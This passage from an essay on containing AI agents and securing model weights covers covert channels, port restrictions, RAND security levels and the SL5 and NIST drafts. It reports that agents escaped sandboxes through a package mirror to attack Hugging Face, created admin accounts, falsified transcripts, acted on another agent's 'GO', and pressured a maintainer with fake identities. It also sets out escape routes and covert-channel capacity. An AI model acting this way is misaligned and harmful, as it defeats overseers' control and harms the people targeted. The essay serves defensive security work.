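- *Covert channels* are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer. Another program can detect this from how fast the system runs.

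(Many later writers also count hidden uses of storage as covert channels.)

Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list every channel in even a moderately complex system. A rule against calling any other program would make a program safe, but he thought it "quite impractical" because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposed instead that a confined program should call only programs that the customer trusts or has also confined.

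Lampson's answer for legitimate and covert channels was masking, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list. The operating system could disguise the program's effect on the load by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. This can be inefficient, so Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

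Lampson pointed out that noise doesn't close a covert channel, because a suitable code will get the data through as long as the program has any effect at all on the system. Take a channel that carries one yes-or-no signal at a time, and suppose the receiver misreads a fraction p of the signals. The most the channel can carry per signal, in bits, is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the receiver misreads 40% of the signals, the capacity C is about 0.029 bits per signal. At ten signals a second, the channel carries 0.29 bits per second. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 15 minutes to leak, and a one-terabyte model about 870,000 years.

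Lampson's dishonest program had an owner waiting outside to collect the data. An agent may have no such accomplice and may have to find a person or system outside to receive its message. But it can search for channels that nobody planned to use and send messages that make other systems act.

### Why closing ports may not contain an agent

The argument against relying on port restrictions has three premises and a conclusion:

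1. An agent needs some channels to do useful work.
2. It can use any channel its host permits, for any purpose.
3. Removing peripherals leaves those channels open.
4. Containment therefore depends on what the remaining channels can carry and what they can cause.

Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to test these premises against what agents have actually done.

### Agents that reached the internet in 2026

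In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access but let them install software from a package mirror, an internal service that supplies copies of public software. The agents used the mirror to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

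METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, did not have a complete record of the agents' activity, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

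OpenAI had some warning of the attack. In late May, about six weeks earlier, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the tests but advised there was no need to stop them. On 5 July staff took the mirror offline and began closing the known gaps, and the tests resumed two days later. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

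This led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models used an internet connection left open by mistake to gain unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed the error. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions either.

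The models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. In any case, an operator could not rely on a model to notice the operator's mistake.

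More cases became public in the autumn. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false murder tip through a website's form, though the tip never reached the police. It also reports that AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, apparently without success. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

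The channels in all these cases were network connections and online services, so disabling USB ports would not have closed any of them. But the cases don't show that agents would ignore a peripheral, because OpenAI's sandboxes were virtual computers in the cloud and probably had no USB devices to try. An agent on a researcher's workstation with a flash drive attached could try to use the drive.

### Whether an agent can work without channels

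OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents broad access because the work required it. Depending on the task, an agent could have a command line, a browser and the ability to install software. OpenAI meant some tasks to run without internet access or tools.

Closing a channel can cause trouble if the task still depends on it. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave one of its agents an impossible spreadsheet task, which referred to files on the internet that the agent could not open. The agent searched for a solution for a long time and eventually tried, without success, to get internet access through the package mirror.

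The July tests had the same problem on a larger scale. They used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operator who closes a channel should therefore check that the agent can still finish its task, or at least give it an acceptable way to report that it can't. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.

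Some tests need very few channels, because an operator could install all the software beforehand and record only whether the agent passed or failed. Even then, the results of 898 tasks could carry 898 bits, enough for three 256-bit encryption keys, if the agents could coordinate which tasks to fail and someone outside knew how to read the pattern. That is far-fetched, but it shows that useful work needs a channel, if only to report the results. A few bits of results are still much easier to supervise than a connection to a package mirror.

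### What an agent can do with a permitted channel

According to METR, the agents could post on the message board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The package mirror's designers had not built it to keep users apart, and all these agents shared one copy of it. In May, agents had built an earlier board without exploiting any flaw, using the shared credentials OpenAI had given them.

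To get from the mirror to the internet, by contrast, the agents had to find and exploit flaws in the mirror's software. An agent can use a permitted channel only for what the software allows, including uses the designers overlooked, though a capable agent may find flaws that let it do more. An operator can read the permissions in advance but can't know about flaws that nobody has discovered.

Most agents didn't do what the premise says they can do. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a minority. Some agents that found the board refused to take part, including one that reasoned that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". At Anthropic, six of 141,006 runs involved incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 tests would expect about four, but the rate is crude because the tests differed in how easily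 a model could reach the internet.

OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. This measure is inexpensive but leaves some risk, and developers may have reasons to test a model without those safeguards when measuring its capabilities.

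Resetting the sandbox between runs gives limited protection because it doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Lampson required a confined program to keep no information from one call to the next, and a fresh virtual machine meets this condition for files. But the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that had trained while agents could still use the earlier one, and deleting the messages did not undo that training. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels and had probably made the idea more obvious to the model.

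### Which channels close when peripherals go

The premise is true of USB devices but not of all peripherals, since network cards and wireless adapters are peripherals too. An operator who removes a server's only network card closes a channel that an agent could have used and cannot restore. But these are the devices operators most want to keep, and a site that counts its USB restrictions as containment has usually removed the peripherals it needed least.

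### The channels on one test server

Suppose an operator tests an agent in a virtual machine on a rack server. All USB ports are off, and the virtual machine has no USB controller. The agent can install packages, use an accelerator and save files to shared storage, and a researcher reads its results.

| Channel | What it can carry or cause | Control | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Any data, at the speed of the link, and attacks on other machines | List of permitted destinations, cap on outbound data | Firewall or switch outside the server |
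| Package mirror | Harmful software coming in, messages between agents, requests to the internet | Read-only set of approved packages, no internet access | The mirror's own server and the firewall around it |
| Shared storage | Messages between agents, stolen files, altered data that others later load | Separate area for each run, read-only datasets | Storage system, under accounts the agent can't use |
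| Logs | Small amounts of data, false records, text that influences whoever reads it | Fixed format, size limit, independent record of the agent's actions | Log collector on another machine |
| Accelerator | Data left in its memory, traffic to other accelerators, signals through its workload | Whole accelerators for one test, memory cleared afterwards | Hypervisor, accelerator firmware and connecting switches |
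| Management controller | Virtual drives, changes to firmware, control of the whole server | No route from the host, isolated management network | BMC settings and management network switches |
| Human reader | Secrets hidden in results, persuasion, requests for access or equipment | Approval by someone who doesn't depend on the agent's account of events | Separate approval system |

All of these controls sit outside the agent's virtual machine, so they should still apply if the agent takes it over. On 9 July two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full administrator rights on the virtual machine around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt but allowed traffic to the package mirror, and the agent got out through the mirror.

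The package mirror illustrates Lampson's rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined itself. The mirror was neither, because it had its own internet access and undiscovered flaws. An operator can avoid this by choosing the packages before the test and copying them to a read-only server with no outside connection. This is a form of masking, because the operator decides in advance what passes between the mirror and the internet, and the agent's requests can't change it.

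A read-only mirror makes the test less realistic, and an agent that can't fetch its own tools may seem less capable than it is. Anthropic argues that developers need to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. For a test of whether a model can attack other systems, the mirror seems the better default, since an underestimate of the model's abilities is easier to correct than a break-in.

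Some agents in OpenAI's tests tried to alter records of their actions. METR reports that agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither account supports relying on a transcript the agent can influence. If an AI model reads the logs, the operator also has to expect that text in them could influence that model.

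A covert channel through the accelerator works only if someone can observe its workload. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres may divide an accelerator among several customers, and they list data leaks between customers and attacks based on indirect signals among the risks. An operator who gives one test the whole server removes most possible observers. Computers also give off radio waves, sound, light and heat that can unintentionally carry data, and shielding is the general countermeasure.

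The researcher receives results through a legitimate channel, so the operator can't simply close it. Thiergart and colleagues call for monitoring to detect steganography, which is hiding data inside something that looks ordinary. A long report or an image gives an agent more room to hide data than a score does. Short results in a fixed format are easier to check, but they give the researcher less information.

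After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI at first denied these research workloads all outbound network access and removed the mirror from their environment. Its longer-term plan puts separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster, and is meant to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. High-risk workloads may reach the internet only through a service that supplies cached content. The plan for securing research infrastructure covers networks, sandboxes, testing and monitoring but not physical ports, which makes sense because the company's agents had got out through software.

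OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the system would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

### People who carry out an agent's requests

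An operator can do things for an agent that no software channel allows, such as approving a blocked connection, running a command under an administrator's account or bringing a flash drive to the server.

Agents have already tried to influence people. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure the human maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from this approach, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

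*Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), andreyex.ru's Russian summary of a BleepingComputer report, describes a less well-sourced case. In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, an AI research organisation. Some posed as an organisation's staff, and agents sent 487 messages through a contact line Epoch AI had set up for them. The instructions to the agents make this a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary work, but an operator with a broken test may create similar pressure by accident.

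OpenAI's agents showed more restraint on at least one occasion. One suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the others to agree or object. Another told it not to, because this would be social engineering (getting access by manipulating people). No control would have stopped the email, so only the agents' judgement protected the dataset's owner.

Operators can decide in advance which requests an agent may make, such as for more time or a particular package, and reject the rest automatically. This is more practical than refusing every request, which would make some work impossible. A request for hardware should never be enough to send a technician to the server. If an agent reports that a disk is full, the technician should check the storage system's own readings, using an account the agent can't use, and act only on an order from another member of staff.

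Approvals also need protection from other agents. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent stopped because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on a real company's systems. A second agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A system that lets agents ask for permission therefore needs a reply channel that only the responsible people can write to, and the agent needs a reliable way to verify who replied.

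OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This helps against a persuasive agent, which could otherwise keep running just by confusing people and giving them more to investigate. The on-call staff who let the tests continue on 27 June would have had to justify that decision under the new rule.

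### What port restrictions still add

The incidents show that port restrictions are not enough to contain an agent, but operators still have good reasons to close the ports.

Removing a device also removes any flaws in the code behind it, as with VMware's virtual USB controllers. This is more valuable against an agent that is good at finding flaws, because the operator doesn't have to find the flaw first or wait for a patch. But the benefit depends on which channels remain, because the agent could still exploit a flaw in one of those, such as the package mirror.

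Software also can't undo the physical removal of hardware. While cleaning up after the attack, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Depending on what such an account controls, an agent may be able to use it to change firewall rules, create more accounts or switch on a disabled port, but not to replace a missing connector. Most of the other controls on the test server would fail if an agent obtained every password.

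Removing the ports makes it harder for people to help an agent, whether they mean to or not. A technician who has misunderstood a request can plug a drive into an open port in seconds. If the server has no port, the technician has to ask for tools, a different machine or an exception, and each gives a colleague a chance to question the original request. A deliberate accomplice also has to find another route, and the operator already monitors some of those, such as the network.

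Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to overlap substantially with defences against misaligned models. This is right for physical removal, since removing a port stops a spy from plugging in a flash drive and an agent from getting someone else to do it. The overlap is weaker for controls that depend on recognising outsiders. OpenAI's agents, for example, began with valid credentials on a service they had permission to use.

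Port restrictions are dangerous mainly because they may reassure people too much. An inspector can see that a USB socket is blocked but can't see from the outside that a package mirror will forward requests to the internet. Anthropic's false statement that its test had no internet access went uncorrected for months because nobody had checked it from inside the test environment. An operator can check this before each test by giving a tester the agent's permissions and asking them to try to reach an outside server.

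If the tester can reach the internet through the mirror, fixing that should come before any work on USB. If the server has no network connection, or only a tightly capped one, the ports and the people who can use them are the most important things to control.

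## What AI security standards and developers require

How strictly a developer should control its ports depends on who might attack it. SL5 means security level 5 on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

### RAND's five security levels

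Each of RAND's security levels describes the security needed to stop a more capable class of attacker, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND presents the lists of measures as benchmarks that security teams can adapt, and stresses that they are not a complete standard.

| Level | Attacker | Ports and devices | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No rule on ports | Guards at the cloud provider's data centre |
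| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Staff training never to plug in an untrusted cable or device; no weights on laptops | Guarded data centre, log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | USB ports disabled for non-approved devices; regular sweeps for unauthorised devices | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the servers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | USB ports removed or filled with epoxy; no cameras, speakers or Wi-Fi parts; no phones, laptops or USB sticks near the weights | Further approval for any one or two people to reach the weights |
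| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network; most communication disabled in hardware; rigorous device inspections | Supervision of everyone who enters |

At RAND's SL2, the rule about USB devices depends on employees remembering it, and the dropped-drive experiments give little reason to expect they will. At SL3, RAND wants software to enforce security policies wherever feasible. At SL4, it wants the most critical protections in hardware because it no longer trusts software to provide them.

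RAND built the scale around human attackers, but it is also a rough guide to what would restrict an AI agent. The SL3 rule would restrict an agent with administrator rights only if something outside the host enforced it. Removing the port, as at SL4, would work regardless of the agent's rights. The SL2 training could help if it made a technician suspicious of an agent's request for a drive, but RAND designed it for devices from strangers.

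SL2 also does not cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. A developer that counts agents as insiders, as Guo and Tomlinson do, should therefore treat SL3 as the minimum.

RAND warns about USB cables, citing one that costs $180 and can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A site that bans flash drives but lets staff bring their own charging cables would still be exposed to this attack.

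At SL3, RAND offers several ways for researchers to work with weights without being able to copy them. One is an isolated room where researchers can run any code on a computer or network that has no outside connection and has USB, Bluetooth and other external connections disabled. Guards or other security measures keep storage devices from entering or leaving. RAND would limit this access to 50 people. It considers the approach promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and hard to scale. The approach depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, which is a reasonable assumption for weights but not for a password or a research idea.

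### How much data RAND would let out

In RAND's SL4 benchmark, hardware caps the data that can leave a protected set of machines each year at a fraction of the weights' size, such as 5%. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12.7 kilobits per second. This rate is enough for about eight agents writing text continuously, while 1 megabit per second would be enough for about 600.

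The SL5 benchmark limits the data leaving an isolated network to 50 gigabytes per month by all routes, including drives and documents. Several people must approve each transfer, and each storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. RAND suggests using optical discs. Weights may leave only through special secure hardware.

The two limits don't match for a one-terabyte model. Fifty gigabytes a month is 600 gigabytes a year, 12 times the SL4 example. The limits would match only for a 12-terabyte model. SL5 includes the SL4 cap on network connections, so most of this data would have to leave on discs, which people can review. But the reviewers would have to notice any part of a model disguised as ordinary research data.

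The SL5 limit looks even looser under RAND's own advice on setting limits. A thief could copy a less precise version of the weights, or only some of them, and still have a useful model. For its SL3 limits, RAND therefore recommends assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. On that assumption, a thief could take a useful copy of a one-terabyte model, at most 100 gigabytes, within two months without exceeding the SL5 limit. A developer should calculate a limit for its own model rather than copy RAND's figure.

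### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of the SL5 draft in March 2026. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the task force, a non-profit project founded a year earlier. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the document.

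They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main defence is a network with no connection to outside networks, where the developer trains its most valuable models and uses them internally. The network can span several data centres and offices, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. The encrypted links between sites each pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product should not expose the traffic.

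This design makes every workstation part of the air gap. An employee who attached a phone to one workstation as a modem could connect the whole network to the internet. The rules for Red Zones are meant to prevent this. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with radio shielding, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

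The Weight Enclaves have even stricter rules. Staff may not write and run code interactively there, and only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature may run. When AI models carry out research, their experiments run on confined machines elsewhere on the network, which keeps untested code written by an agent away from the weights. The model behind the agent still runs inside the enclave.

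Each rack in an enclave that processes protected models also needs its own shielding, which reduces the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues say the shielding is needed because a spy might pick up the signals, and because an advanced model might deliberately vary them to send messages. Although the second reason concerns a misbehaving model, they state that this version has no mitigations specific to misaligned AI. They expect later versions to address that threat more directly.

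### What the SL5 draft leaves out

The draft lists additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls. It includes SC-15(3), on cameras and similar devices, but omits SC-41, on ports, and the entire media protection family, which covers the handling, storage and disposal of drives and discs. A developer that followed only this document would remove its Wi-Fi adapters but might leave its USB ports open.

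Thiergart and colleagues included only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chip designs, in the current version of the SL5 standard. They did not intend it as a complete list, and say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The complete version will build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which includes SC-41 but doesn't specify which ports to restrict, so the complete SL5 standard could leave them unspecified too.

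Developers that plan to block ports can leave this until later, since a technician can do it after delivery. Those that want servers without ports need to decide earlier, because they have to specify this in the order and the manufacturer may take a long time to produce a custom design. Thiergart and colleagues already ask developers to negotiate security features with accelerator makers before chip designs are final, and could ask them to do the same with server makers at little extra cost.

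The missing media controls are a bigger problem, because the draft relies on encrypted drives for large transfers out of an enclave. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but doesn't specify who may write data to a drive or how to dispose of it. A developer would have to take those rules from another document.

### NIST's draft on AI data centres

In their NIST draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson compared AI data centres with the supercomputers that scientists use, and looked for threats that NIST's existing security guidance for those supercomputers misses. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. It is meant as a basis for later guidelines, and private companies may use it voluntarily.

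They divide an AI data centre into four zones:

- The *computing zone* holds the accelerators that train and run models.
- The *data storage zone* holds datasets, models and checkpoints.
- The *access zone* connects the data centre to users and outside data.
- The *management zone* holds the systems that administrators use to configure and monitor everything else.

The zones help staff decide which ports to close first. An infected drive in one computing server may at first affect only that server, but one in the management zone could give an attacker a route to the BMCs of the whole cluster. The management zone also has far fewer machines, so staff can secure and inspect it sooner.

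Guo and Tomlinson's draft has no advice on USB ports or removable media. It also excludes the building, the site perimeter and the people who work there, which a separate initiative will cover. Both projects could easily omit port security, each assuming that the other had dealt with it, because the building affects who can reach a port and the computing environment determines whether the host accepts a device.

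One general recommendation is zero trust, which requires every user, device and program to keep proving that it is authorised. This works for servers and laptops, which can hold cryptographic keys, but not for ordinary USB keyboards and flash drives. A developer that wants zero trust at its USB ports would have to add authenticated adapters or do without such keyboards and drives.

Another principle is that people should give final approval to actions with serious consequences. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of putting a new model into service. The same rule would suit requests to reopen a port or attach a drive, especially when an agent makes the request.

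### Company policies and outside checks

AI companies have their own policies that link a model's capabilities to the security it needs. RAND cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples. In 2024, it found that such policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. Many of the experts it interviewed understood that AI developers and other organisations already used many of the measures at the lower security levels. RAND relied on interviews and documents, so its findings don't show whether any particular company had disabled its USB ports.

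Current best practices at leading AI developers do not reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale, according to the SL5 Task Force's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

OpenAI has given its own account of its security changes since its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the changes concern networks, sandboxes and monitoring. METR's investigators studied what the agents had done, not whether the new controls work. Anthropic likewise reviewed its own test runs. An outsider can't learn from either review what happens when someone plugs a drive into one of the company's servers.

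RAND's benchmarks include much more testing than this. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation reviews the system and tries to break in. At SL3, an elite outside team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials so it can act as an insider. At SL4, the developer also runs software alongside the weights that constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. A similar test for ports would be to attach an unapproved drive and keyboard to randomly chosen machines and see whether anyone noticed.

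The SL5 draft is weaker on certification because it lets a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a Red Zone meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Officials at Los Alamos approved security plans without inspecting the computers, which is a reason for doubt.

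### Letting outside auditors in

Strict isolation makes outside checks harder. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, third parties never get access to the weights or the protected machines. Taken literally, this rule would exclude the outside testers who are to get any access they need under the SL3 benchmark. Thiergart and colleagues would allow escorted visitors into Red Zones.

Some audits need little access. An auditor can check whether the USB ports work by walking along the racks with an escort and a test device supplied by the site, and can study how a model behaves by sending it questions through a controlled connection. But studying the model's internal workings may require direct access to the weights.

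A developer could give such an auditor a secure room like the one in RAND's SL3 benchmark, with a locked-down, developer-owned laptop that stays there. The laptop would need no working USB ports or wireless adapter, and the auditor's own phone and computer would stay outside. Any software the auditor wanted to use would go through the same screening as other incoming files. The auditor could take the findings out as a short text file or on paper, after a check for secrets.

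This arrangement protects the weights but makes the auditor somewhat less independent. The developer controls the laptop, so it could alter what the auditor sees, and it could use the check on outgoing findings to censor them. The auditor could reduce the first risk by inspecting the laptop beforehand and bringing test programs with known results. To reduce the second risk, the two sides could agree in advance that the developer may remove technical secrets but not conclusions, and that a third party will settle disputes.

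### What isolation costs

The most immediate drawback is slower research. Much AI research consists of changing a few lines of code, running them and looking at the result. In a Weight Enclave, each change would have to pass testing and be signed before it could run. This would be especially hard on interpretability researchers, who need access to a model's weights to work out how it produces its answers. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives full access to the weights and so doesn't fit any of its approved methods.

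RAND's SL4 benchmark suggests waiting at least 24 hours before accepting a change to the code that controls access to the model weights, so that several people have time to object. It also allows only software that has passed a thorough security review. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail that review because they rely on so much other code, so the developer would have to secure those platforms or write its own.

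Security staff are another expense. At SL3, RAND calls for a team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. At SL4, it calls for about 100 people or more, including at least ten with direct experience of the kind of attacks capable states can carry out.

The SL5 draft's ban on direct connections between enclaves would rule out training one model at several sites, which may be the hardest thing to give up. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres through dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can work together almost in real time, which gets around the limits on power and cooling at any one site. They also warn that attackers could intercept traffic on such links. Daily deliveries of drives are a poor substitute for these connections.

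A developer that needs more power than one site can supply would then have to choose between a smaller model and weaker security. If its competitors kept their fast connections, it would probably choose weaker security.

### Whether developers will adopt SL5

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed on the details of SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about what would work at all. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures most likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture were the most controversial. For example, some experts thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm normal work.

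Both sides of that last dispute may be right about different uses, since a narrow connection suits internal research much better than a public service. RAND itself assumes that the models it discusses need to be available online, which makes complete isolation unrealistic for much of the industry's business.

RAND's alternative is a new kind of hardware security module (a sealed device that uses secrets without revealing them). It would hold the weights and be able to run or fine-tune the model, but not output the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches, and the device would let a developer serve customers without isolating the model completely. But nobody had built one for large models when RAND wrote, and RAND said that reaching SL5 was not yet possible.

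The SL5 Task Force thinks that, by default, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the incentive to steal a model to be strongest when that automation becomes possible.

Under this proposal, developers would prepare for SL5 without committing to it. They would be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Buildings take years to construct, and chip designers can't add a security feature to accelerators they have already made, so a developer that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late, however much it spends. Preparing now lets a developer keep its researchers working at full speed until the threat justifies slowing them down.

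The case for preparing is strong, but developers may still not make the switch. Competitors will still be moving fast, and the developer will have the same reasons to wait as before. Six months is also long enough for a thief to steal a model many times through an uncapped connection. Tightening the controls afterwards would protect later models but would not recover the stolen one.

Port restrictions are among the easier parts of SL5 to adopt early. A developer can order workstations without wireless adapters, ask its server suppliers for models without unnecessary USB ports, and lock the ports it needs to keep. These steps don't slow researchers who are running code, and they remain useful even if the developer never adopts the rest of SL5. Banning personal phones and restricting drives are more disruptive, so a developer could introduce them first in the management zone and the rooms that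 hold weights, where fewer people work.
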